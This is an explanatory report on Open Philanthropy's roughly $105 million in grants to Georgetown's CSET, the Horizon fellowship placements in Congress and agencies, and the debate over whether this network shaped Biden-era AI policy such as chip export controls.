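# Open Philanthropy's funding of CSET and the dispute over its influence on US AI policy

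## What the grant records show about Open Philanthropy and CSET

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research center at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. Its staff study how artificial intelligence, advanced computing and biotechnology affect national security, and they brief officials and congressional staff on their findings. CSET opened in early 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose main causes include reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some CSET staff later took senior jobs in the Biden White House. Since 2023, journalists, policy researchers and Open Philanthropy's defenders have argued over how much this funding has shaped US AI policy.

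Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a report from Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate possible grants and "recommend" them, and Good Ventures supplies the money. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, citing its growing work for other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By its own count, it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

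Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes reducing catastrophic risks, including catastrophic AI risk, which is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. According to *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), the grantmaker chooses causes in a similar way, by considering how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how much philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much further progress more money could buy. It has funded AI safety work since 2015, reasoning that competing companies will underinvest in safety when they get the rewards and others bear the risks.

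### The grants and their sum

Open Philanthropy's public records contain four grants to CSET, all paid through Georgetown.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch of CSET, over five years |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years |
| After the August 2021 grant | $3,330,000 | Study of dual-use research in the biosciences, over three years |
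| **Total** | **$105,250,000** | |

Open Philanthropy's long page on the launch grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, also links to both general support grants of 2021. On its two-paragraph page for the August 2021 award, Open Philanthropy described the money as an addition to its original support, particularly for work on security and AI. The donors' foundation, Good Ventures, lists the same amount and date in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The $3.33 million came from a different program, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. It funded a project on the extent and risks of dual-use research, meaning biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, and Open Philanthropy hoped the results would inform policymakers.

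These four items account for the other totals in circulation. In 2021, CSET announced a funding increase of $42 million. No single grant is that size, but the August and biosecurity awards total $42.25 million, and CSET's announcement refers to "agreements" in the plural. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported the $42 million alongside the original $55 million. Those two figures add up to $97 million, which omits the $8 million from January 2021.

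CSET used the figure "more than $100 million" for the years 2019 to 2025. The phrase was slightly ambiguous because it described CSET's total funds, which by then included money from other donors. CSET's annual report for 2023 resolved the ambiguity by listing Open Philanthropy as the only donor in the band for $100 million or more (CSET, 2023). The two general support grants and the launch grant total $101.92 million even without the biosecurity project.

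Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET are very large for a university think tank. The Hewlett Foundation, another long-standing supporter, gave CSET $300,000 over 24 months in December 2023, according to its *Georgetown University* record, and another $275,000 for one year in October 2024. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* entry lists $250,000 for convenings and research on the federal government's use of generative AI. Open Philanthropy's August 2021 award alone was about 130 times the larger Hewlett grant.

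### The case Open Philanthropy made in 2019

Luke Muehlhauser investigated the launch grant for Open Philanthropy and announced it on February 28, 2019, in a short notice, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. The accompanying grant page is the fullest public statement of Open Philanthropy's motives. Open Philanthropy wrote the page for publication, and CSET's staff reviewed it first, so it is better evidence of what both were willing to say publicly than of everything they discussed.

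Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action to grow as AI research advanced, but it did not start from a law it wanted passed. It thought that funding decisions or regulation could greatly change AI's benefits and risks, in ways that depended on details nobody could foresee in 2019. It therefore concluded that the quality of the advice reaching policymakers mattered a great deal, and that a center able to give good advice over many years was worth an unusually large grant. The page calls this a "hits-based" approach, in which a funder accepts that many grants will fail for the sake of a few very large successes.

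But Open Philanthropy also argued on the grant page that national security and foreign policy circles were often "overly focused on technological superiority". It took the point from *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, whose outreach it had funded. Danzig argues that being ahead of a rival does not prevent accidents or deal with what he calls emergent effects, which appear only in a system as a whole. His example is the First World War. For AI, Open Philanthropy's examples were arms races and first strikes by a state afraid of losing its weapons if it waited. It feared that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such dangers much worse, and it wanted a policy apparatus that "internalizes concern" about them.

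The grant records show that Open Philanthropy was paying for expertise and also hoped that this expertise would influence people in a particular direction.

The choice of founders fits this double aim. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research organization. Open Philanthropy praised his government experience and unusual attention to the risks of new technology. It also believed he shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. The page lists no such tie for most of the other founders it names. William Hannas had been the lead China science and technology analyst at the CIA's open source branch, Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon,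 and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces.

Open Philanthropy's grant page repeated three goals that CSET had set for itself. Two are ordinary think tank work: assessing technology abroad, and writing reports and briefings with practical policy options. The other was to prepare Georgetown students and faculty, as well as CSET's own staff, for "key roles within the policy community". Moving CSET staff into government was therefore an openly declared purpose from the start.

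The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 is one legal route for such moves. It lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and other governments for a limited time. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) includes universities among the eligible lenders on its program page, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. Under older official guidance, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, people on loan may supervise federal employees and are subject to federal conflict-of-interest laws. Outsiders have trouble judging how much agencies rely on the law, and the Government Accountability Office found that even OPM lacked complete and accurate data. Open Philanthropy did not mention the IPA in 2019, but the law matters for any university center that wants to place people in government.

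The grant page also records Open Philanthropy's reservations. It worried that the project might be premature, since so little was known about advanced AI that useful advice might be impossible. It also worried that "heavy government involvement in, and especially regulation of, AI" could come too early and do harm, and that CSET might bring this about by drawing attention to the subject. It was reassured by its belief that CSET shared its caution. These reservations count against describing the 2019 grant as the opening move in a campaign for AI regulation. But the worry was about regulation "at this time", so it doesn't show what Open Philanthropy wanted four years later, when AI systems were far more capable.

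Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny's leadership contributed substantially to the case for the original grant, and that it "would need to reconsider" its support for CSET's future plans if Matheny left. Matheny left for the White House in early 2021, and the $38.92 million grant followed in August, with Dewey Murdick, the former director of data science, in charge. Open Philanthropy may have reconsidered and liked what it saw, but its brief page for the August grant has nothing on the subject. CSET presented the enlarged grant as a vote of confidence in its work and its "policy outcomes", and Murdick told The Hoya that the new money was a validation after the risk of the launch funding.

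Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, replaced Murdick as head of CSET on September 2, 2025, initially as interim executive director (CSET, 2025). By August 2026 she was executive director, according to CSET's staff page for *Helen Toner*.

### CSET's rules and its other donors

CSET's published *Funding Policy* requires donors to share its interest in security and emerging technology and to respect its intellectual independence. Policymakers' questions and the staff's own ideas determine the research agenda. CSET does not lobby or advocate for policies, although its publications may include a researcher's assessment of which actions would serve security. An official reading a list of recommendations may not notice the difference between such an assessment and advocacy.

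The conflict-of-interest rules concern individuals. Georgetown's general policy on financial conflicts applies, and employees must also tell their managers about outside obligations, relationships or material interests that overlap with their work. CSET keeps these disclosures in an internal register, which the public cannot inspect. Managers review them twice a year and whenever a new project begins. If they see a conflict, they can require a disclosure in the report or take the person off the project. These rules are sensible for an analyst who owns shares in a chip company, but they do little to address a center's reliance on one donor for most of its budget. The policy sets no limit on a single donor's share of the budget and has no rule on whether donors may see drafts.

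CSET publishes donors in bands, without exact amounts, so its 2023 list gives only a rough estimate of Open Philanthropy's share. If every other donor on the list had given the most its band allows, their gifts would total about $22 million, and Open Philanthropy's $105 million would be 82 percent of the total. If they had all given the least, its share would be about 96 percent. These estimates exclude any help from Georgetown itself. Murdick wrote in the same report that CSET would diversify its funding in 2024.

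Later lists make the dependence harder to see. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) changed the top band to "$10,000,000+", and it has stayed that way. In September 2026, Open Philanthropy was the only funder in that band, still listed under its old name. The current list alone doesn't show whether it gave $10 million or $100 million.

Many of the smaller donors on CSET's list now come from the technology industry. Google.org and the Musk Foundation each gave between $1 million and $10 million, as did the Hewlett Foundation, the donor Craig Falls and two other foundations. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gave between $200,000 and $500,000. Microsoft, Apple, Google Research and the data company Scale AI each gave less than $200,000, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Danzig is also a small donor. Several of the companies have a direct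 commercial interest in the rules CSET writes about, so the broader funding has made CSET less dependent on Open Philanthropy but has also introduced new, though much smaller, conflicts of interest.

The 2021 money was due to last through 2025, and there is only partial public information about who has replaced it. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names its 2025 donors. Falls and Google.org gave at least $1 million each. Eric Schmidt, the NobleReach Foundation, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million, and Apple, Nvidia and a few others gave less. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is on the list.

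The gift bands add up to a minimum of only about $2.4 million for that year, while Open Philanthropy's awards averaged $15 million a year from 2019 to 2025. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the top band has no upper limit and CSET may still have had money left from earlier years. CSET's annual reports do not include accounts of income and spending, and it has not yet published a donor list for 2026, so it is unclear whether Coefficient Giving has renewed its support.

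### From money to findings

Grant records provide strong evidence, without anonymous sources, of why Open Philanthropy funded CSET, how much it gave, and how much CSET depended on it. Open Philanthropy created CSET and supplied more than four-fifths of its declared gifts through 2023. It said in advance that it hoped to change how security officials think about AI and to help prepare people for policy jobs.

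The form of the grants does not settle whether Open Philanthropy shaped any particular finding. Nearly all of the money went to launching CSET or to its general support, and only the $3.33 million biosecurity grant was for a single named project. Murdick said in 2021 that such funding freed researchers from short-term project deliverables, and it means that Open Philanthropy was not commissioning reports one at a time. But a center with one dominant funder has an obvious reason to avoid displeasing it, and that pressure would not appear in a grants database. Tessa Baker, then director of operations, told The Hoya that the funder's trust rested on CSET pursuing the mission stated in the grant agreement. The public grant pages summarize that mission but do not reproduce the agreement.

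CSET's output does not clearly show that the center speaks for its donor. Toner has said in an interview with CSET that the center has no house view and that its researchers can disagree even on contentious questions. In April 2025 it held a symposium titled *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, though its main funder had warned against fixating on technological superiority. The title proves little about what the speakers said. Showing that the funder influenced a finding would require drafts, correspondence with the funder, or testimony from the researchers.

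## Politico's 2023 investigation and the replies to it

On October 13, 2023, Politico published *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington*, by Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology lobbying. Drawing on documents, interviews and public biographies, Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows held their posts through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit about a year old. Bordelon treated CSET as part of the same network.

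The Senate was then working out how to regulate AI, and several fellows worked for senators closely involved. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter about Bordelon's findings, Lazzaro (2023) reported that each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Blumenthal had just helped propose requiring companies to get a government license to develop the most advanced AI models. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

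Lazzaro called this influence covert, which is an exaggeration. Bordelon used public biographies, and Open Philanthropy names all 15 members of the first cohort and their hosts in its grant record.

### How a Horizon placement works

Open Philanthropy launched the program in 2021 as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. Remco Zwetsloot ran it and then co-founded Horizon to take it over. The "nearly $3 million" in Bordelon's article is a grant of $2,869,940. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* dates the grant to January 2022. It comes to about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, including training and other costs. Ten fellows went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to the Senate.

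Zwetsloot described how Horizon places its fellows in an interview for *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). Fellows first spend about ten weeks in part-time training on how policymaking works. They then talk to offices and think tanks that might want them. If both sides agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for a year or two. In 2023, most fellows earned $105,000 and recent graduates earned $70,000.

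The host still directs the fellow's work under the terms for the 2027 cohort, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Pay has risen to $130,000, and a new senior grade pays at least $190,000. More than 90 percent of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government, so a placement often leads to a much longer stay in Washington.

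Offices like these arrangements because they gain a specialist without paying a salary. When Open Philanthropy planned its first round, it noted that 100 offices had been interested in 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in 2019.

Zwetsloot was on the team that launched CSET. While helping to hire its staff, he saw technically skilled people fail to move into policy work because they lacked experience, which gave him the idea for the fellowship. Open Philanthropy's first call for applicants listed CSET as a possible host, and one of the 15 fellows went there. CSET researchers also testified before Congress as experts. A senator could therefore receive advice from a fellow on staff and testimony from a CSET researcher, with Open Philanthropy funding both salaries.

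### Conflict of interest

Open Philanthropy had close ties to two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Helen Toner of CSET was on the board when the article appeared. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Moskovitz held a stake in the company.

Tim Stretton directs work on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. He objected that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and might write its own rules. "That is a conflict of interest," he said. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated that quote in 2025. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, also objected.

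Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organization whose founders had begun as consultants to Open Philanthropy and had always meant to set up on their own. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing fellows, according to *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, The New American's hostile summary of the Politico article. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the relationship had been "really hands-off" from the start, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want it to produce specific policy outcomes. He added that people who have worked at AI companies are sometimes their sharpest critics.

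The program's early documents complicate Levine's answer. Under Open Philanthropy's 2022 call for applicants, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, a placement could be extended only if the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy all agreed. Open Philanthropy also planned to pay some fellows directly in the first round. These arrangements gave it a formal role in the program when the fellows in Bordelon's article went through it, but they don't show that anyone at Open Philanthropy steered a fellow's work.

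Horizon also relied on the same donors after it became independent. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, puts Horizon's 2022 revenue at $11,937,990, exactly the sum of two gifts it lists: $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, dated 2023, and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the larger gift could have covered more than four years at that rate. The Maurice Amado Foundation, which the Chronicle named as another supporter, gave only $10,000 in 2023. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $6.45 million, but it passes on money for many wealthy clients, so the original donor is hard to identify.

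This dependence matters because the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars fellows whose pay comes mainly from "a single company, individual, or industry" from working on issues related to that funder's interest. Fellows must also avoid the appearance of a conflict. The committee's guidance does not define "interest". If it includes a cause the funder cares about, the rule would seem to bar Horizon's Senate fellows from working on AI at all, at least in the early cohorts. If it means a financial stake, the case for a conflict rests mainly on Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. The Examiner reported no ruling against a Horizon fellow.

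Moskovitz responded to the concern about personal gain by pledging to give any profit from the Anthropic stake to charity, and in 2025 he transferred the stake to a nonprofit. The transfer removed most of that concern, though it came two years after the disputed placements. It did not address the other concern, that a donor with firm views about AI was paying people who advised senators on it.

### Other privately funded fellowships

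Open Philanthropy cited two older programs as precedents for Horizon's model: TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, and the much larger AAAS fellowship. Several AAAS fellows have had sponsors with a more obvious stake in legislation than Open Philanthropy had.

POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* describes one such case, in which the American Nuclear Society, an AAAS partner, paid a Senate fellow $60,000 in 2016. That year the fellow worked on an energy bill with nuclear provisions that the society had lobbied on, and the society endorsed the bill. POGO saw an apparent conflict of interest but did not claim that the society had used its fellow to manipulate the bill. It also found that only half of the 26 AAAS fellows in the Senate in 2017–18 had filed both required ethics forms.

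In December 2023, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund AI fellows, whom AAAS had placed in Senate offices. Stretton's objection fits these fellows better than Horizon's, because the companies helping to fund them make the products that the Senate was considering regulating.

The comparison shows that Horizon's arrangement was ordinary for Washington, but that is weak evidence that it was sound. POGO complains that Congress tolerates such conflicts everywhere. POGO also places fellows in Congress, but it makes them agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO. The House does not require fellows to disclose who pays them. The Senate does, but fellows can name the program that pays them without naming its donors.

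Horizon's forerunner differed from the older programs in how it chose fellows. Open Philanthropy's staff said in 2021 that fellows would have much the same experience as those in TechCongress or AAAS, but that staff were particularly keen to support people who shared the funder's focus on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology.

### Whether Horizon selected for belief

Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment. That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 launch announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*. Apart from seniority, the first quality it listed was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". Longtermists hold that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, and they often rank catastrophic AI risk among their main concerns. The application form asked candidates how their plans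 aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals.

In the looser 2022 call, Open Philanthropy wanted people with "an interest in, experience with, or expertise relevant to" the long-term effects of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. Someone could qualify on expertise alone, but Open Philanthropy still presented the program as a way to help people interested in its priority areas. Fellows placed by October 2023 would have applied in one of these two rounds. Horizon's claim is more credible for later cohorts, since applicants in 2026 are asked for subject knowledge and the notice mentions no cause.

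A person can share a funder's concern about catastrophic AI risk and still oppose licensing. An anonymous source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. However, the 2021 announcement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and would have attracted sympathetic applicants whatever the selectors asked for.

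### Distraction from present harms

The critics in Bordelon's article also thought the network was focusing Congress on the wrong problem. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argued that talk of future catastrophe was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Venkatasubramanian also questioned how likely the catastrophes were and the basis for the predictions. The critics feared that if Congress spent its limited time on distant dangers, companies would escape rules that could restrain them now.

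Tessa Baker, speaking for CSET, told Politico that its researchers also study present harms. Some placements support a similar reply from Horizon. One member of the first cohort went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Zwetsloot gave auditing AI tools for equity as an example of fellows' work, and another fellow helped run the government's free COVID test and mask program. These examples show that the network did not work only on catastrophic risks, but they leave unclear how much of the fellows' time in the Senate went to each kind of risk.

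The senators' own output gives the charge only weak support. In May 2024, Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published their plan for AI legislation, the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Three of the four had hosted fellows. They promised to minimize AI's risks "in the near and long term", which is vague but suggests they had not forgotten about present harms. To support the charge, critics would need to identify a bill on present harms that stalled because its sponsors had turned to catastrophic risk instead.

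Some lawmakers also lost interest in the catastrophic risks, so any attention the people around Open Philanthropy had captured in Congress in 2023 did not last long. That year, Representative Ted Lieu said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems and called for regulation. By 2024 he was co-chairing the House's AI task force and wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Politico reported his change of mind in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, an article about a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta.

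### Licensing and the leading firms

Raji's other argument was about regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. She told Politico that only a few companies could meet the demands of a licensing system, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Venkatasubramanian agreed that limits on who may work on risky AI would favor today's leading companies. Because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, the critics thought its network was promoting a policy that would protect those companies.

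Levine argued that the rules would instead give smaller developers an advantage. The rules would apply to frontier models, the most capable and expensive systems, which only companies with vast resources build. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore bear costs that start-ups and independent researchers would avoid. In his view, the smaller developers could safely be exempt because their systems were less dangerous.

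Levine and Raji were talking about different competitors. The exemption would help a start-up with a modest product, as Levine said, provided that lawmakers set the threshold high enough. It would not help a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, because that company must cross the threshold before it can compete. A $5 million compliance bill, for example, would be trivial for a company with billions in revenue but serious for a challenger training its first frontier model. Licensing adds another danger, because officials can delay or refuse permission, and established companies usually have more influence over how officials define an acceptable applicant.

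The threshold would also need regular revision, because as computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit based on computing power or cost covers more and more developers, including some that Levine's argument assumes are exempt. His defense therefore works only if the rule is narrow and kept up to date. Raji's objection is strongest against licensing and weaker against lighter duties, such as reporting accidents, which a challenger could meet without waiting for approval.

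Neither account fully explains the lobbying in 2024. Meta and IBM led the campaign against frontier rules, which is odd if the rules would have favored the biggest companies. But if the rules would have given small companies an advantage, it is equally odd that smaller start-ups and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz joined the campaign. Some of these smaller opponents may have expected the burden to reach them over time, or objected to regulation on principle.

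Congress never enacted Blumenthal's licensing plan, so nobody has observed its effect on competition. A more recent draft bill, described in Axios' *AI+ Government*, would require "large frontier developers" to write and carry out risk plans before they release new models, and to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, the federal government's center for AI standards and testing. The draft follows Levine's principle of putting the duties on the largest developers.

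### Whether a fellow changed a bill

Bordelon established that the ties existed, that fellows worked in influential offices, and that Open Philanthropy had funded their placements. At least one fellow very likely worked on a bill, since Open Philanthropy listed "drafting legislation" among a congressional fellow's likely tasks. But the public evidence rarely shows whether a fellow changed a policy or only drafted what a senator already wanted.

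The closest case so far concerns chip export controls, the US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Many effective altruists favor them. The Washington Examiner found that Horizon's profiles mention a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who supported export controls and another at the Commerce Department who researched them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying top chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defense bill.

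Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped shape the act. National security hawks also want tight controls on chips for China, so the senator may have supported such controls without the fellow's influence. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

Senate disclosure forms list a fellow's pay and its source but not the bills the fellow worked on, so they cannot settle such cases. POGO could link the nuclear society's fellow to the energy bill only because Senator Lisa Murkowski had publicly thanked, by name, the staff who worked on it.

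## What government records show about CSET staff, RAND and Biden's AI policies

There is better evidence about the executive branch than about Congress. Former CSET staff held senior jobs in the executive branch and worked directly on the disputed policies, and some of the documents are public.

At least four people went from CSET to the Biden administration. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He held posts at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president. In July 2022 he became head of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that does much of its research for the government, according to an OECD profile, *Jason Matheny*.

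Ben Buchanan, who had run CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025. He was a director for technology at the NSC and Biden's special adviser on AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy*, and is now a professor at Johns Hopkins.

Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow at CSET, was at the NSC over the same four years and led the development of export control policy, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Saif Khan, who had studied chip supply chains at CSET, covered semiconductors and AI at the NSC. Khan was also the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI, according to a profile from IFP, the think tank where Khan now works.

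Chhabra is the only one of the four who went on to work for an AI company. He is head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026). That ratio is fairly typical of former Biden staff who worked on AI policy. Pirate Wires looked at 35 of them and found that most had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry.

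These appointments fit CSET's stated aim of preparing people for policy roles, and Matheny had wanted something similar before CSET existed. In 2017 he told an effective altruism conference that there was "low-hanging fruit" in government jobs and that even fairly junior officials could have "incredible influence". Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quotes the speech and a RAND spokesperson's reply that Matheny is interested in encouraging talented young people to enter public service.

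But before CSET, Matheny had already run an intelligence research agency, and Chhabra had worked at the NSC and the Pentagon, according to CSET's *Tarun Chhabra*. A new administration looking for people who understood both technology and China would probably have considered them even without their time at CSET.

### Who paid for Buchanan's appointment

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence about any of these appointments, drawing on files the Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House on loan under the IPA. Buchanan stayed on Georgetown's payroll, and the government reimbursed the university each month for his salary and benefits.

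Taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work. Georgetown advanced the money for a few weeks at a time, and CSET's donors did not subsidize the appointment. Philanthropy, by contrast, pays for Horizon fellows.

Under the IPA, the agency and the lending organization negotiate how to split the cost, and the agency can pay all, some or none of it, so an IPA placement alone does not show who paid. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) recounts that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of a White House science office official who later became the office's chief of staff.

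Buchanan told the Examiner that he had met every legal and ethical requirement and had taken direction only from Biden and senior White House aides. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean the center or its donors were dictating anyone's views.

The reimbursement does not remove every possible conflict of interest. Buchanan was on leave from a university whose center depended on Open Philanthropy, and someone who expects to return to such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor. The federal conflict-of-interest law that applied to him mainly covers the financial interests of officials, their close family and their employers. Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic was less directly connected to Buchanan, since Moskovitz was a donor to his employer.

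On July 1, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission about the use of the IPA for AI staff. In the Commerce letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he noted that agencies had reported only 150 AI hires while completing all the tasks that Biden's AI executive order had set for the first 180 days. He suspected that they had relied on borrowed staff to do so. He described the IPA as a way to get talent "at no cost", and wrote that Moskovitz was using it to pay fellows at the NSC, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department.

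Buchanan's file contradicts that account for at least one prominent appointment. The claim about who pays is more plausible for Horizon fellows in federal agencies. But Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, and his office called the fellows "Big-Tech funded" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. Moskovitz was an individual investor in one AI company, and his money reached the fellows through a grantmaker and a separate nonprofit. That can still be a conflict of interest, but a different one from a company paying officials.

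Cruz asked the four agencies for the name and duties of every person on loan and the written agreement for each loan, which would normally show who paid. He gave them until July 15, as Axios' *Scoop* reported. The White House was not among the four, so even full answers would have left out Matheny, Buchanan and Chhabra. When the Examiner returned to the subject in 2026, it quoted Cruz's letters but no replies from the agencies, and Cruz's office did not respond to its request for comment.

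The letters also left out Horizon fellows in Congress, who come under congressional ethics rules and not the IPA.

### Chip export controls

The Examiner called Buchanan's work on chip export controls one of his main achievements and cited a description of him in Semafor as "one of the key architects". The Examiner article then treats two different rules as one.

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued a much broader rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew the broader rule that May but left the 2022 controls on China in place.

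The case for CSET's influence is strongest for the 2022 controls. Khan's research at the center, listed on CSET's *Saif Khan* page, included a proposal for multilateral controls on both advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Khan, Chhabra and Buchanan then worked on this subject at the NSC. It is rarely this easy to trace an idea, the person who wrote about it and the eventual policy from a think tank to the White House.

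The policies did not exactly match Khan's recommendations. Khan wanted allies to act together, but the United States acted alone in 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed the next year. In remarks on CSET's website, Khan also stressed that controls should be targeted to minimize "collateral effects", which is hard to reconcile with the worldwide reach of the 2025 rule.

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the original CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, also wrote in a personal capacity that the chip controls were among the steps against the worst AI risks that had "arguably" come from years of work by dozens of people, mostly out of public view. This admission from inside the network is useful, but he did not name CSET in that passage, and a grantmaker has an obvious reason to believe that this kind of work succeeds.

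Many officials wanted such controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from much of the world's chip supply. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant commerce secretary for export administration, said the Biden administration considered China's ability to produce advanced computing systems on its own a "per se national security threat", according to ITPro Today's *Biden's Science Adviser Explains the New Hard Line on China*.

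Liza Tobin was China director at the NSC under both Trump and Biden. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), she argued that China wants to be self-sufficient in advanced AI chips but is not yet, so letting it buy American ones gives it "a bridge" until it is. Her argument does not depend on any view about whether AI might escape human control.

Given this support, the US would likely have imposed some chip controls on China even without CSET. The former CSET staff probably had more influence on when the controls came and which chips and machines they covered than on whether they came at all. This is an inference from their jobs and Khan's earlier research, and confirming it would require the NSC's internal drafts.

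The evidence that Anthropic was behind the controls is much weaker. Moskovitz invested in the company in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration, but Anthropic had not released a product when the controls came out in 2022. The letter that the Examiner cites, urging Trump to keep export controls, dates from 2025. Anthropic's support for the policy then, unsurprising for a company with Chinese competitors, does not show that officials had adopted it for Anthropic's sake more than two years earlier.

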